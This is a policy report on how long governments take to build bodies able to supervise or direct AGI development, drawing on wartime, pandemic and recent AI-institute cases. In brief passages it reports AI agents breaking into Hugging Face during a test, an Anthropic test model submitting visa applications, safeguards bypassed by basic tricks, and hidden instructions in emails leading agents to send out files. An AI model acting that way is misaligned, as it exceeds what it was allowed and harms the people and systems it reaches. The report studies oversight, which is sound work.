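The government could save as much time by starting recruitment early as by abolishing confirmation. If a temporary team began recruiting on the day the president signed the law, hiring and clearance would take 203 days, and the Senate would finish confirming the director within that period. The total would again be 375 days. Without early recruitment, a director who waited only 18 days for confirmation, as Mullin did, would reduce the total to 393 days.

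Other plausible assumptions make the schedule longer:

- If Congress took as long as it did over atomic energy, the total would be 662 days.
- If clearances took the 243 days that contractors wait, it would be 627.
- If the body could make only 25 offers a week, its last recruits would start 11 weeks after the first, on day 609.

The president must also decide to propose the body, and this decision took between 58 and 268 days in the three main cases. If we add the middle value, 180 days, to the basic schedule, the typical recruit starts work 712 days after the trigger, or just under two years.

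## How fast have new bodies been built in an emergency?

A few emergency bodies have opened much faster than the schedule for 300 cleared staff, because they avoided most of its steps. In 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme, 105 days after declaring a public health emergency. Americans received the first authorised doses 213 days after the announcement. In 1942 the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District 57 days after President Roosevelt gave it the job of building the atomic bomb plants. But the government had taken nearly three years to get that far, and the District needed almost three more to test a bomb.

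| Body | Opening | Legal basis | Main source of staff | First result (days after opening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Committee | 21 October 1939 | President's appointment | Existing officials | First research money, February 1940 (more than 100) |
| National Defense Research Committee | 27 June 1940 | Order of the Council of National Defense | Scientists under contract | Funds for uranium research, 1940 (at most 187) |
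| Office of Scientific Research and Development | 28 June 1941 | Executive order | Scientists under contract | Report that a bomb was feasible, November 1941 (152) |
| Manhattan Engineer District | 13 August 1942 | Army general order | Army engineers and contractors | Trinity test, 16 July 1945 (1,068) |
| Space Force | 20 December 2019 | Act of Congress | Air Force Space Command | First launch, 26 March 2020 (97) |
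| Operation Warp Speed | 15 May 2020 | Agreement between two departments | Health and defence departments | First authorised doses, 14 December 2020 (213) |

### Nearly three years to create the Manhattan Engineer District

The atomic bomb project has no public trigger because the government kept the work secret. The best substitute is 11 October 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The Manhattan Engineer District opened 1,037 days later.

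Roosevelt acted quickly at first. He appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met ten days after his talk with Sachs. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the government's first payment was $6,000, in February 1940. Scientists had already asked the Army and Navy for money and got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, so private foundations paid for most of the early work.

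The committee is the clearest example of a body that started fast but went badly. It opened almost at once, but its task was to review research and advise the government, and it had very little money. By early 1941 senior scientists were complaining to Vannevar Bush, who by then was in charge of government science, that Briggs was too slow.

Bush had built a stronger organisation above the committee. In June 1940, with France about to fall, he got Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. A year later he got the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) placed it inside an existing emergency office that could supply its personnel and accounting services. Roosevelt appointed the director himself. Members of the new office's committees worked unpaid, and it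 could take over existing contracts and sign new ones with universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories.

Even with better organisation, it was still unclear whether a bomb was possible. Two scientific reviews in May and July 1941 gave Bush no assurance of early military use. The British MAUD Committee then reported that about ten kilograms of uranium 235 would make a bomb, which could be ready in roughly two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt approved the project on 19 January 1942.

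If that approval marks the end of recognition (R), then R took 831 of the 1,037 days, and creating the District took the other 206. Some of the delay was scientific, and no administrator could have prevented it. But two refugee physicists in Britain had begun the calculations behind the MAUD report in 1940, so a better-funded American committee might have reached the same conclusion sooner.

### Three more years to test a bomb

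Roosevelt approved the Army's role on 17 June 1942. The next day, according to the Nuclear Museum, Colonel James Marshall received orders to organise the new district. The National Park Service treats 18 June as the District's founding date, but the table uses 13 August, when the Army established it by general order. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers notes that much of the District's staff came from existing engineer districts.

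The first month went poorly. Marshall delayed buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and nobody had clear authority to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army. The project also struggled to get priority for scarce materials. The Nuclear Museum's *Colonel James C. Marshall’s Interview*, recorded in 1965, covers his trips from office to office seeking approvals.

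General Leslie Groves took over on 17 September, and within two days he had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority rating. The host agency and its legal powers had not changed, so the improvement probably came from his drive and wider authority, though Marshall's preparations may also have helped.

The Manhattan District opened 1,068 days before the Trinity test, but most of that time was spent on engineering, so the figure is a poor measure of how long the District took to organise itself. In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped one of four methods of making bomb material and decided to go straight to full-scale plants for the other three. Construction of the first plutonium production reactor began in August 1943, and it started up in September 1944. Los Alamos received its first plutonium in February 1945.

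The war gave the District powers that a peacetime AGI project would lack. When the District was short about 2,500 electricians, the Army found them among its own soldiers. The Army also created a Special Engineer Detachment in May 1943, so that drafted men with useful skills could work on the bomb instead of going into combat. By 1945 the detachment had more than 3,000 soldiers, 1,800 of them at Los Alamos, according to *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), a history by NNSA, the agency that now maintains American nuclear weapons.

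Secrecy also let Groves avoid most of the usual political arguments. It delayed the debate over who should control atomic energy until after Hiroshima, which is partly why the wartime project could move so fast.

### What Operation Warp Speed borrowed

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) dates the partnership's announcement to 15 May 2020, while GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) puts it in April. The table uses the May date. The first authorised doses came 318 days after the declaration of a public health emergency on 31 January.

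Companies were well ahead of the government. Vaccine research had begun in January, and the first clinical trials were under way by the end of March. Some companies could adapt older technology, such as the method Janssen had used for an Ebola vaccine.

Pfizer's vaccine was the first to get emergency authorisation, but the company paid for its own development and sold doses to the government in advance. Moderna's vaccine, authorised a week later, is better evidence of what Warp Speed could do because it relied much more on federal money and government scientists. Even so, Moderna's first trial had started before Warp Speed existed.

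The programme supplied money, buying power and practical help. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, about $8.8 billion of it through "other transaction" agreements, which avoid some federal purchasing rules. The health department already had an office that funded vaccines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could authorise a vaccine for emergency use before full approval. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw work to expand factories. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts ahead of other orders. They also requested 16 defence staff to check quality at two plants until those plants could hire their own.

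Like Groves, the programme's leaders paid for several approaches at once, backing six vaccines based on three technologies so that one failure would not end the effort. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during clinical trials and ran some trial phases at the same time. This saved months, at the risk of wasting money on vaccines that did not work.

Manufacturing was slower. The goal was 300 million doses, but by 31 January 2021 companies had released only 63.7 million, about 32 percent of what Pfizer and Moderna had agreed to deliver by the end of March. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. Working capacity therefore came in December 2020 if it means having an authorised vaccine, but later if it means meeting the production goal.

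The borrowed staff also had to leave eventually. The partnership dissolved by the end of 2021, and GAO found that the health department had no strategy for meeting its workforce needs after the defence department left. The health department disagreed with GAO's recommendation on this. The wartime science office was temporary too. President Truman ended it by executive order, which is reproduced in the Truman Library's *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. Temporary bodies are better suited to a task with an end, such as producing a vaccine, than to open-ended supervision of AGI.

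### The Space Force

The Space Force fits less well here, because no single emergency prompted it and it needed an act of Congress. In 2017 the House voted for a separate space service, but the final defence law left it out. On 18 June 2018, President Trump publicly ordered the Pentagon to create one. He signed the law 550 days later, on 20 December 2019, so the Space Force took about as long to open as the Department of Homeland Security.

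In the last step, the law turned Air Force Space Command into the Space Force, which opened the same day with about 16,000 military and civilian staff assigned to it. The new service stayed within the Department of the Air Force, which still provided much of its support.

The Space Force's first launch put a military communications satellite into orbit 97 days after the service was created, but the Air Force had ordered the satellite years earlier, so the launch is weak evidence that the service could already operate under its new leadership. Satellite units from the Army and Navy did not start joining until the fiscal year that began in October 2021. Like NASA, the Space Force converted one existing organisation much faster than it brought in parts of others.

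### Which factors made the difference?

The fast cases share several features. The Uranium Committee had some of them too but achieved little, so it is a useful comparison.

| Feature | Uranium Committee | Manhattan Engineer District | Operation Warp Speed | Space Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action instead of a founding law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Host agency | Loosely, through Briggs | Army | Two departments | Department of the Air Force |
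| Staff from existing bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ample money at the start | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One clear task | No, it advised | Yes | Yes | No |

Executive action saves time, but it was not enough to get the Uranium Committee working quickly. Congress can also pass a founding law quickly. It created the Transportation Security Administration 69 days after the September 2001 attacks.

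The executive bodies also depended on laws that Congress had already passed. *Executive Order 9219* (Roosevelt, 1942) gave the science office special wartime contracting powers under an act from December 1941. Warp Speed relied on existing laws covering emergency authorisation and industrial production. A president who wants to direct private AI companies may not already have such broad powers.

Borrowed staff and a host agency help a new body open quickly, as they did in the 1947 handover of the atomic plants and at the Advanced Research Projects Agency. But this works only if another part of government already employs people with the right skills. The Army had thousands of engineers in 1942, whereas most people who can train an advanced AI model work for private companies.

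The Uranium Committee differed most from the District and Warp Speed in lacking money and a clear task. Leaders of the two later projects could judge every decision by whether it brought a bomb or a vaccine closer. "Direct AGI development safely" is a much vaguer instruction, and officials could disagree for months about what would satisfy it.

These comparisons cannot show how much each feature contributed. The District and Warp Speed also had a president's close attention, during a war and a pandemic respectively, which may explain both the money and the speed. Both are famous partly because they succeeded, and failed emergency projects with the same features are easy to overlook.

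### What could a government prepare in advance?

Governments could shorten the work by preparing a draft law, standby powers or a reserve of specialists with security clearances. The evidence is strongest for standby powers. In 2020 existing law already allowed officials to authorise vaccines for emergency use and prioritise supply contracts. For AI, Congress could decide now who may inspect or halt a training run, and under what conditions. Legislators would still have to argue about control, but they could do so before an emergency. Nobody has tested such a law, and AI companies might challenge its first use in court.

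Drafting laws in advance seems to help most with administrative details, and much less with disputes over who should be in charge. The War Department's early draft did not prevent the long fight over the Atomic Energy Act, but the planning that NASA's predecessor did before the Space Act passed saved time afterwards.

The specialist reserve is still a proposal. Mahmood recommends a part-time reserve for the US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 that places cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though this does not show how many could supervise AGI research. Reservists could keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Mahmood suggests that Congress give the Department of War $100 million for a pilot and its security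 clearances.

At five days a week, 130 days is 26 weeks of full-time work, which would be long enough to staff a new body while it recruited permanent employees. Conflicts of interest are a harder problem. Someone who still works for an AI company, or owns shares in one, would be a poor choice to rule on that company's training runs. But excluding such people would remove much of the expertise that makes a reserve attractive.

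The schedule for setting up a body of 300 people is 532 days, including 203 for recruitment and clearance. If all 300 came from a cleared reserve and secure premises were ready, this would save roughly 203 days. The remaining 329 days are for Congress to pass the law and the Senate to confirm the director.

### Could AI tools speed up the work?

AI tools could plausibly draft job descriptions, compare applicants, check security forms for missing information and summarise background investigations. None of the fast cases provides evidence on how much time this would save in creating a government body, so any estimate is conjecture.

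The schedule limits how much time AI tools could save. If they halved the 55 days of recruitment and the 148 days of clearance, the total would fall from 532 days to about 430. If they eliminated both steps, recruits would still need 46 days to leave their old jobs, and the total would be 375 days. AI tools could also help senators' staff prepare for votes, but they would not require senators to vote sooner.

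Agencies would also have to adopt the tools before the emergency. Mahmood reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned AI agents, which can act on a computer with little supervision, for lack of clear security guidance. Attackers can trick an agent into sending out sensitive files by hiding instructions in an email or document, which is a serious risk for a system that handles security clearance records. Agencies are also short of secure computing capacity for classified work.

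These obstacles may matter less by the time a government decides to act, since it would probably do so only once AI was much more capable. But the companies developing AGI would have the same AI tools or better ones, and fewer rules about using them. AI could shorten both the time to build the institution (B) and the time until AGI (A), and may well shorten A by more.

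## How long have governments taken to build AI bodies since 2023?

Since 2023, governments have been quick to open AI bodies whose job is to advise or test. The US Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting 11 days after President Trump announced it. The British and American institutes that test AI models published their first results about 13 months after being announced. The European Union's AI Office waited 921 days for the power to enforce rules on the companies behind the most capable models. None of these bodies runs the development of these models, and none has the staff or legal powers to take it over.

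Most of these bodies had no trigger as clear as Sputnik, so the lead times here start at the announcement and leave out the time governments took to decide they needed a new body. For the first two, the closest thing to a trigger was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Counting from that day would add 145 days to the British figures and 336 days to the American ones.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

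The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. On 18 June, 55 days later, it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. When he arrived, the department responsible for AI had one full-time frontier AI researcher.

The taskforce published its first progress report on 7 September and changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. At an international summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November, day 192, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The summit gave the team a fixed date to work towards, much as the November 2001 law did for American airport screening.

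The taskforce could move this fast because it was part of an existing department, which already had a budget, a payroll and offices. It needed no act of Parliament. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and he brought in outside research groups while still hiring.

The institute published its first model test results on 20 May 2024, 392 days after the announcement. It had tested five unnamed models. Several could solve simple hacking problems meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones, and basic tricks could get around the safeguards of all five. The results are a reasonable sign that the institute could do its job by then, because evaluating models was its main task and its own staff ran the tests.

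By then it had more than 30 technical staff, and by 2025 more than 100. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a narrower focus on crime and national security.

The institute has grown without gaining legal powers. Companies decide whether to give it access to a model before release, and it had trouble getting that access early on. It cannot delay a release or instruct companies on training.

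### The American institute

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Department of Commerce. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director 98 days later, on 7 February 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million for the first year, while the British taskforce started with £100 million.

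OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements on 29 August 2024 to let the institute test their models before and after release. On 19 November, day 384, the institute published its first test of a company's model, an Anthropic system it had examined jointly with the British institute.

The agreements came 204 days after Kelly's appointment, and the published test came only 82 days later. Negotiating access may therefore have delayed the institute as much as hiring did, though its staff were preparing their methods in the meantime.

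Both institutes took almost the same time to publish test results, 392 days and 384. They worked closely together, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would. They were quicker than the 532-day schedule for a body of 300 cleared staff, but they started with a few dozen people at most, had no founding law and didn't need a Senate vote on the director.

A body created without a law is also easy for the next government to change. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order on AI under which the institute had worked, and Kelly left the following month. That June the commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its work towards national security and American competitiveness. It continued to test models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

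Congress has been slow to give the centre a basis in law. Committees in both chambers approved bills for a permanent AI testing body in 2024, but none became law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026, on day 967, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill, by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and the centre had by then been testing models for well over a year without a founding law.

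Meanwhile, American law gave the centre no power over companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing or approval.

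### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, established the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The Office took over the Commission's existing directorate for AI, whose director, Lucilla Sioli, became head of the Office. The Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff, and it had more than 125 by 2025.

Its powers come from the EU's AI Act, and they arrived in stages:

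- The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021.
- It came into force on 1 August 2024.
- Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, started to apply on 2 August 2025.
- The Commission's power to enforce those duties, through the AI Office, began on 2 August 2026.

The whole process took 1,929 days from the proposal, or more than five years. The legislative step took longer than it did for any of the three historical American bodies. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the Act regulates AI across the whole economy and the 2021 proposal hardly dealt with general-purpose models. Legislators added most of the rules on those models later, partly in response to ChatGPT.

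The Office also needed less time to prepare than the 921 days between its creation and its enforcement powers, because that period included a year legislators gave companies to adjust before they could face penalties. The Office's record on deadlines is mixed. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how companies can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it with the Office's help and finished on 10 July, 69 days late.

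The AI Office has much stronger powers than the British or American institutes. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could make a company change how it handles a dangerous model, but they do not let European officials choose what the company trains next or run the training themselves.

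### Two American efforts with deadlines

The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025, aims to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. It is unclear how many it had placed by late 2026.

Even at full size, the Tech Force would be a way of hiring people for other agencies, not an AGI body. Its members might modernise a payment system or help the military use AI. They could later become some of the staff of an AGI body, if their terms had not run out.

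The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is more relevant to this report, because Congress told it to prepare for AI more advanced than current systems, including AGI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

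The act allowed only 104 days for this, which is realistic for a committee of people who already work for the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Doing so would be a modest achievement, since a signed memorandum can be enough to create a committee on paper, and the report will be a better test.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump said he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The two are similar mostly in name. Congress created the Space Force by law, whereas Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October and gave its leadership roles to four serving officials.

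Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, whose Office of Personnel Management also runs the Tech Force. Fortune reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The White House released little detail about the Force, and it is unclear whether it has its own support staff or budget.

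If the trigger was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the announcement took about 75 days. That is longer than the 27 days President Bush took to create the Office of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks, though nobody died in the Hugging Face breach.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started the 120 days the Force has for its work. Its report is therefore due on 12 February 2027, eleven days later than if the 120 days had started with Trump's announcement.

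At that meeting the Force divided up its work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees:

| Committee | Leader |
|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |

Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also lead a working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six technology companies signed in September. The president's council of science advisers will evaluate the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. Almost every task went to someone who already had an office and staff elsewhere, which largely explains why the Force could start so soon.

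The Force has no legal powers of its own, but its leaders have some through their other jobs. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force works the same way. According to Bracewell, its members come from the FBI and other existing parts of the department, and they can ask to hear about AI cases before prosecutors bring charges.

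The Force dealt with its first incident almost immediately, after a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning carried no new penalty. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* cites a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Hindustan Times reports that the charter does propose examining whether the law should require companies to report breaches to the government.

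A second meeting, on 12 November, covered national standards for reporting incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. One obstacle was that a 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. Only Congress could renew the law, though the Force could recommend that it do so.

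The most concrete result came on 3 December, 60 days after the announcement, when officials met the six companies in the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
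- Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January.

Both dates fall before the Force's 120 days run out, so it should be able to see whether the companies kept their promises, but it can do little by itself if they did not. The companies and their auditors also do most of the work, so these commitments are better evidence that officials can negotiate quickly than that the government can supervise AI development.

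Critics in Congress say the Force is no substitute for legislation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or be a public relations exercise. The White House set up the Force for only 120 days, so it could end in February unless Trump extends it. Supporters could argue that a temporary group is a sensible way to work out what a permanent agency should do, but the Office of Homeland Security spent eight months as a coordinating group before Bush proposed a department, and little of that time went into designing one.

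### Is Congress creating a permanent agency?

Several members of Congress proposed AI security bills in the second half of 2026, but the main ones would put the work inside existing agencies.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very powerful AI system. The department would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As written, the bill might not cover that breach, which began in a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

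The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But the bill would let a company release its model if the government did not finish the review in time, so a shortage of qualified reviewers at the NSA could result in a model being released without a completed review.

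The ROOT CAUSE Act is the only one of these bills that would create a new body. Its National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would sit within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and investigate major incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no power to regulate or enforce rules. A companion bill would set up a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from universities, national laboratories and companies.

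Each of these bills will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, and the next Congress may be keener to act. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

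However, old disputes over jurisdiction have already reappeared. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A permanent AI agency would threaten their jurisdiction and that of several departments.

### Why testing is faster than directing

A testing body can start small because AI companies build the models, pay for the computing and employ the researchers. The tester needs access to the models and a few dozen skilled people. If it is late or makes a mistake, the company still has a working model. An institution directing AGI development would be responsible for training the models. It would have to decide which experiments to run and who may see the results, and get thousands of people in several companies to comply.

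The new bodies are also small compared with the organisations that earlier institutions inherited. NASA started with almost 8,000 staff. Britain's institute, the best example of quick technical recruitment, took about two years to reach 100 technical staff. A government could build an AGI authority around Britain's institute or CAISI, but it would still have to recruit most of the staff.

The testing institutes would still give a new authority a useful head start. Their staff know how to measure dangerous capabilities and have working relationships with the companies, and some have security clearances. An authority that took over the institutes might avoid the first year of hiring and negotiating access. It would save the most time if its job were to decide whether companies may proceed, and much less if it trained models itself.

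So far, bodies with more legal power have taken longer to start using it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the EU's long wait was partly deliberate. But the fast American and British bodies were all set up without a new law to give them power. In the three historical cases, Congress took up to 302 days to pass such a law.

| Body | Announced or required | Leadership | First output | Staff | Legal power over AI companies |
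|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | 24 April 2023 | Chair named 18 June 2023 (day 55) | Progress report, 7 September 2023 (day 136); model tests, 20 May 2024 (day 392) | One researcher in June 2023; more than 30 technical staff in May 2024; more than 100 in 2025 | None |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | 1 November 2023 | Director named 7 February 2024 (day 98) | Test of a company's model, 19 November 2024 (day 384) | A small team in a science agency | None |
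| EU AI Office | 24 January 2024 | Existing director became head in 2024 | Code of practice, 10 July 2025 (day 533) | More than 125 in 2025; plan for more than 140 | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and support fines, since 2 August 2026 (day 921) |
| US Tech Force | December 2025 | Office of Personnel Management | Number of placements unclear | Goal of about 1,000 | None |
| Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee | Law of 18 December 2025; due by 1 April 2026 | Two senior defence officials | Report due 31 January 2027 | Serving officials | None |
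| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Chair named the same day | Charter, 15 October 2026 (day 11); report due 12 February 2027 (day 131) | Four serving officials lead it; support staff unclear | None of its own; relies on the FTC and the Justice Department |

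## Can a government take control without building a new institution?

A government can control a private company without creating a new agency, by giving the company orders and leaving its staff in place. This is the strongest objection to judging the government's speed by the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security, because it implies that the time to build an institution (B) could be close to zero.

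A government can give orders quickly without building a new institution. American presidents took over the railroads in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952, each within two days of announcing it. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models because of a Commerce Department letter it had received that day. Directing the work inside an AI company is harder, because the government also needs supervisors who understand the work, researchers who are willing to stay, and protection against spies.

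### The railroads and the steel mills

President Wilson took over the railroads on 28 December 1917, two days after proclaiming that he would. The railroad companies had tried to coordinate among themselves since the United States entered the First World War in April, but by winter freight had backed up across the East. A 1916 law already let the president take over transport in wartime, so Wilson did not have to wait for Congress.

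President Wilson put William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, in charge of the railroads. McAdoo's first order told railroad officers and employees to carry on with their jobs, and he recruited experienced railroad executives to help him run them. Congress didn't pass a law on compensating the owners until 83 days after the takeover. In May 1918 McAdoo removed the railroad presidents from day-to-day control, because they still answered to their shareholders, and appointed a federal manager for each line. The government gave the railroads back on 1 March 1920.

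If the trigger was the declaration of war on 6 April 1917, the lead time to government control was 266 days. Recognition (R) took the first 264 days, and the takeover took only the last two.

Truman moved even faster in 1952, during the Korean War. On the evening of 8 April, hours before a strike was due to begin, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their mills for the government, and production continued. The companies sued at once. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled by 6 votes to 3 that Truman had acted without legal authority. He returned the mills, and the steelworkers began a strike that lasted 53 days.

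Unlike Wilson, Truman had no law authorising him to take control. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes but decided against it, which counted heavily against Truman in court.

Both takeovers were easy because the government mainly wanted people to keep doing their usual work. A government that took over an AI company to slow it down or turn its research to military uses would be asking the staff to change what they do.

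### Which powers could the government use now?

The best-known power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the Act lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. It also provides loans to expand production and allows voluntary agreements with industry. The government has to pay for what it orders. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, the Act does not typically let the government seize a company or dictate every aspect of a product's design. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

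Officials can place a priority order under the Defense Production Act within days, as they did for vaccine suppliers during Operation Warp Speed. Presidents still use the Act regularly. Biden relied on it in 2023 to make AI companies share safety test results, until Trump repealed Biden's order. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) describes an October 2026 plan to increase fuel production.

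For AI, the most natural use of the Act would be to get computing power. Ordering a cloud provider to reserve chips for a government project would resemble earlier orders for industrial goods, but ordering a company to retrain a model without its safety limits would be new.

Contracts can go further, because the company agrees to the terms. The government could pay a developer on condition that it moves sensitive work to secure premises, gets clearances for its staff and lets officials inspect training runs. But the company can refuse, and the money may not be enough to persuade it. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI developers, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Investors later valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

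The Department of Energy could host a government AGI project. It inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories and still uses contractors to run them. It also has guarded sites, its own system of security clearances and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2025 Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to build a shared AI platform for science, and asked for a first working version within 270 days. He therefore gave even an established department with its own laboratories about nine months for a much easier task than developing AGI. The department's scientists have tested AI models for nuclear risks, but private companies train the most capable models and have far more computing power for training. An AGI project at the department would still need the companies' researchers and probably their data centres.

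A government could also take part ownership of AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported in June that Trump had spoken favourably of this idea. But part ownership might bring little control. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without getting a board seat.

| Route | What it allows | How fast it acts | Main limit |
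|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, and money for production | Days | Unclear whether it covers changes to a model |
| Export controls | Limits on which people may use a model | The same day | Can restrict a model but not direct research |
| Contracts | Whatever the company accepts, including security rules | Depends on negotiations | The company can refuse |
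| Department of Energy as host | Use of existing sites, clearance system and laboratories | Quickly for existing staff, more slowly for new data centres | Little experience of training the most capable models |
| Part ownership | A shareholder's rights | Depends on the deal | May carry no say in research |

### How the government used its powers against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to override its objections.

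Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University who studies industrial policy, told AP that the government had never used the Act to force a company to make a product the company considered unsafe. Anthropic also could not simply have switched off its model's safety limits on the Pentagon's orders. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* explains that developers build these limits into a model through training, so removing them produces a different system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

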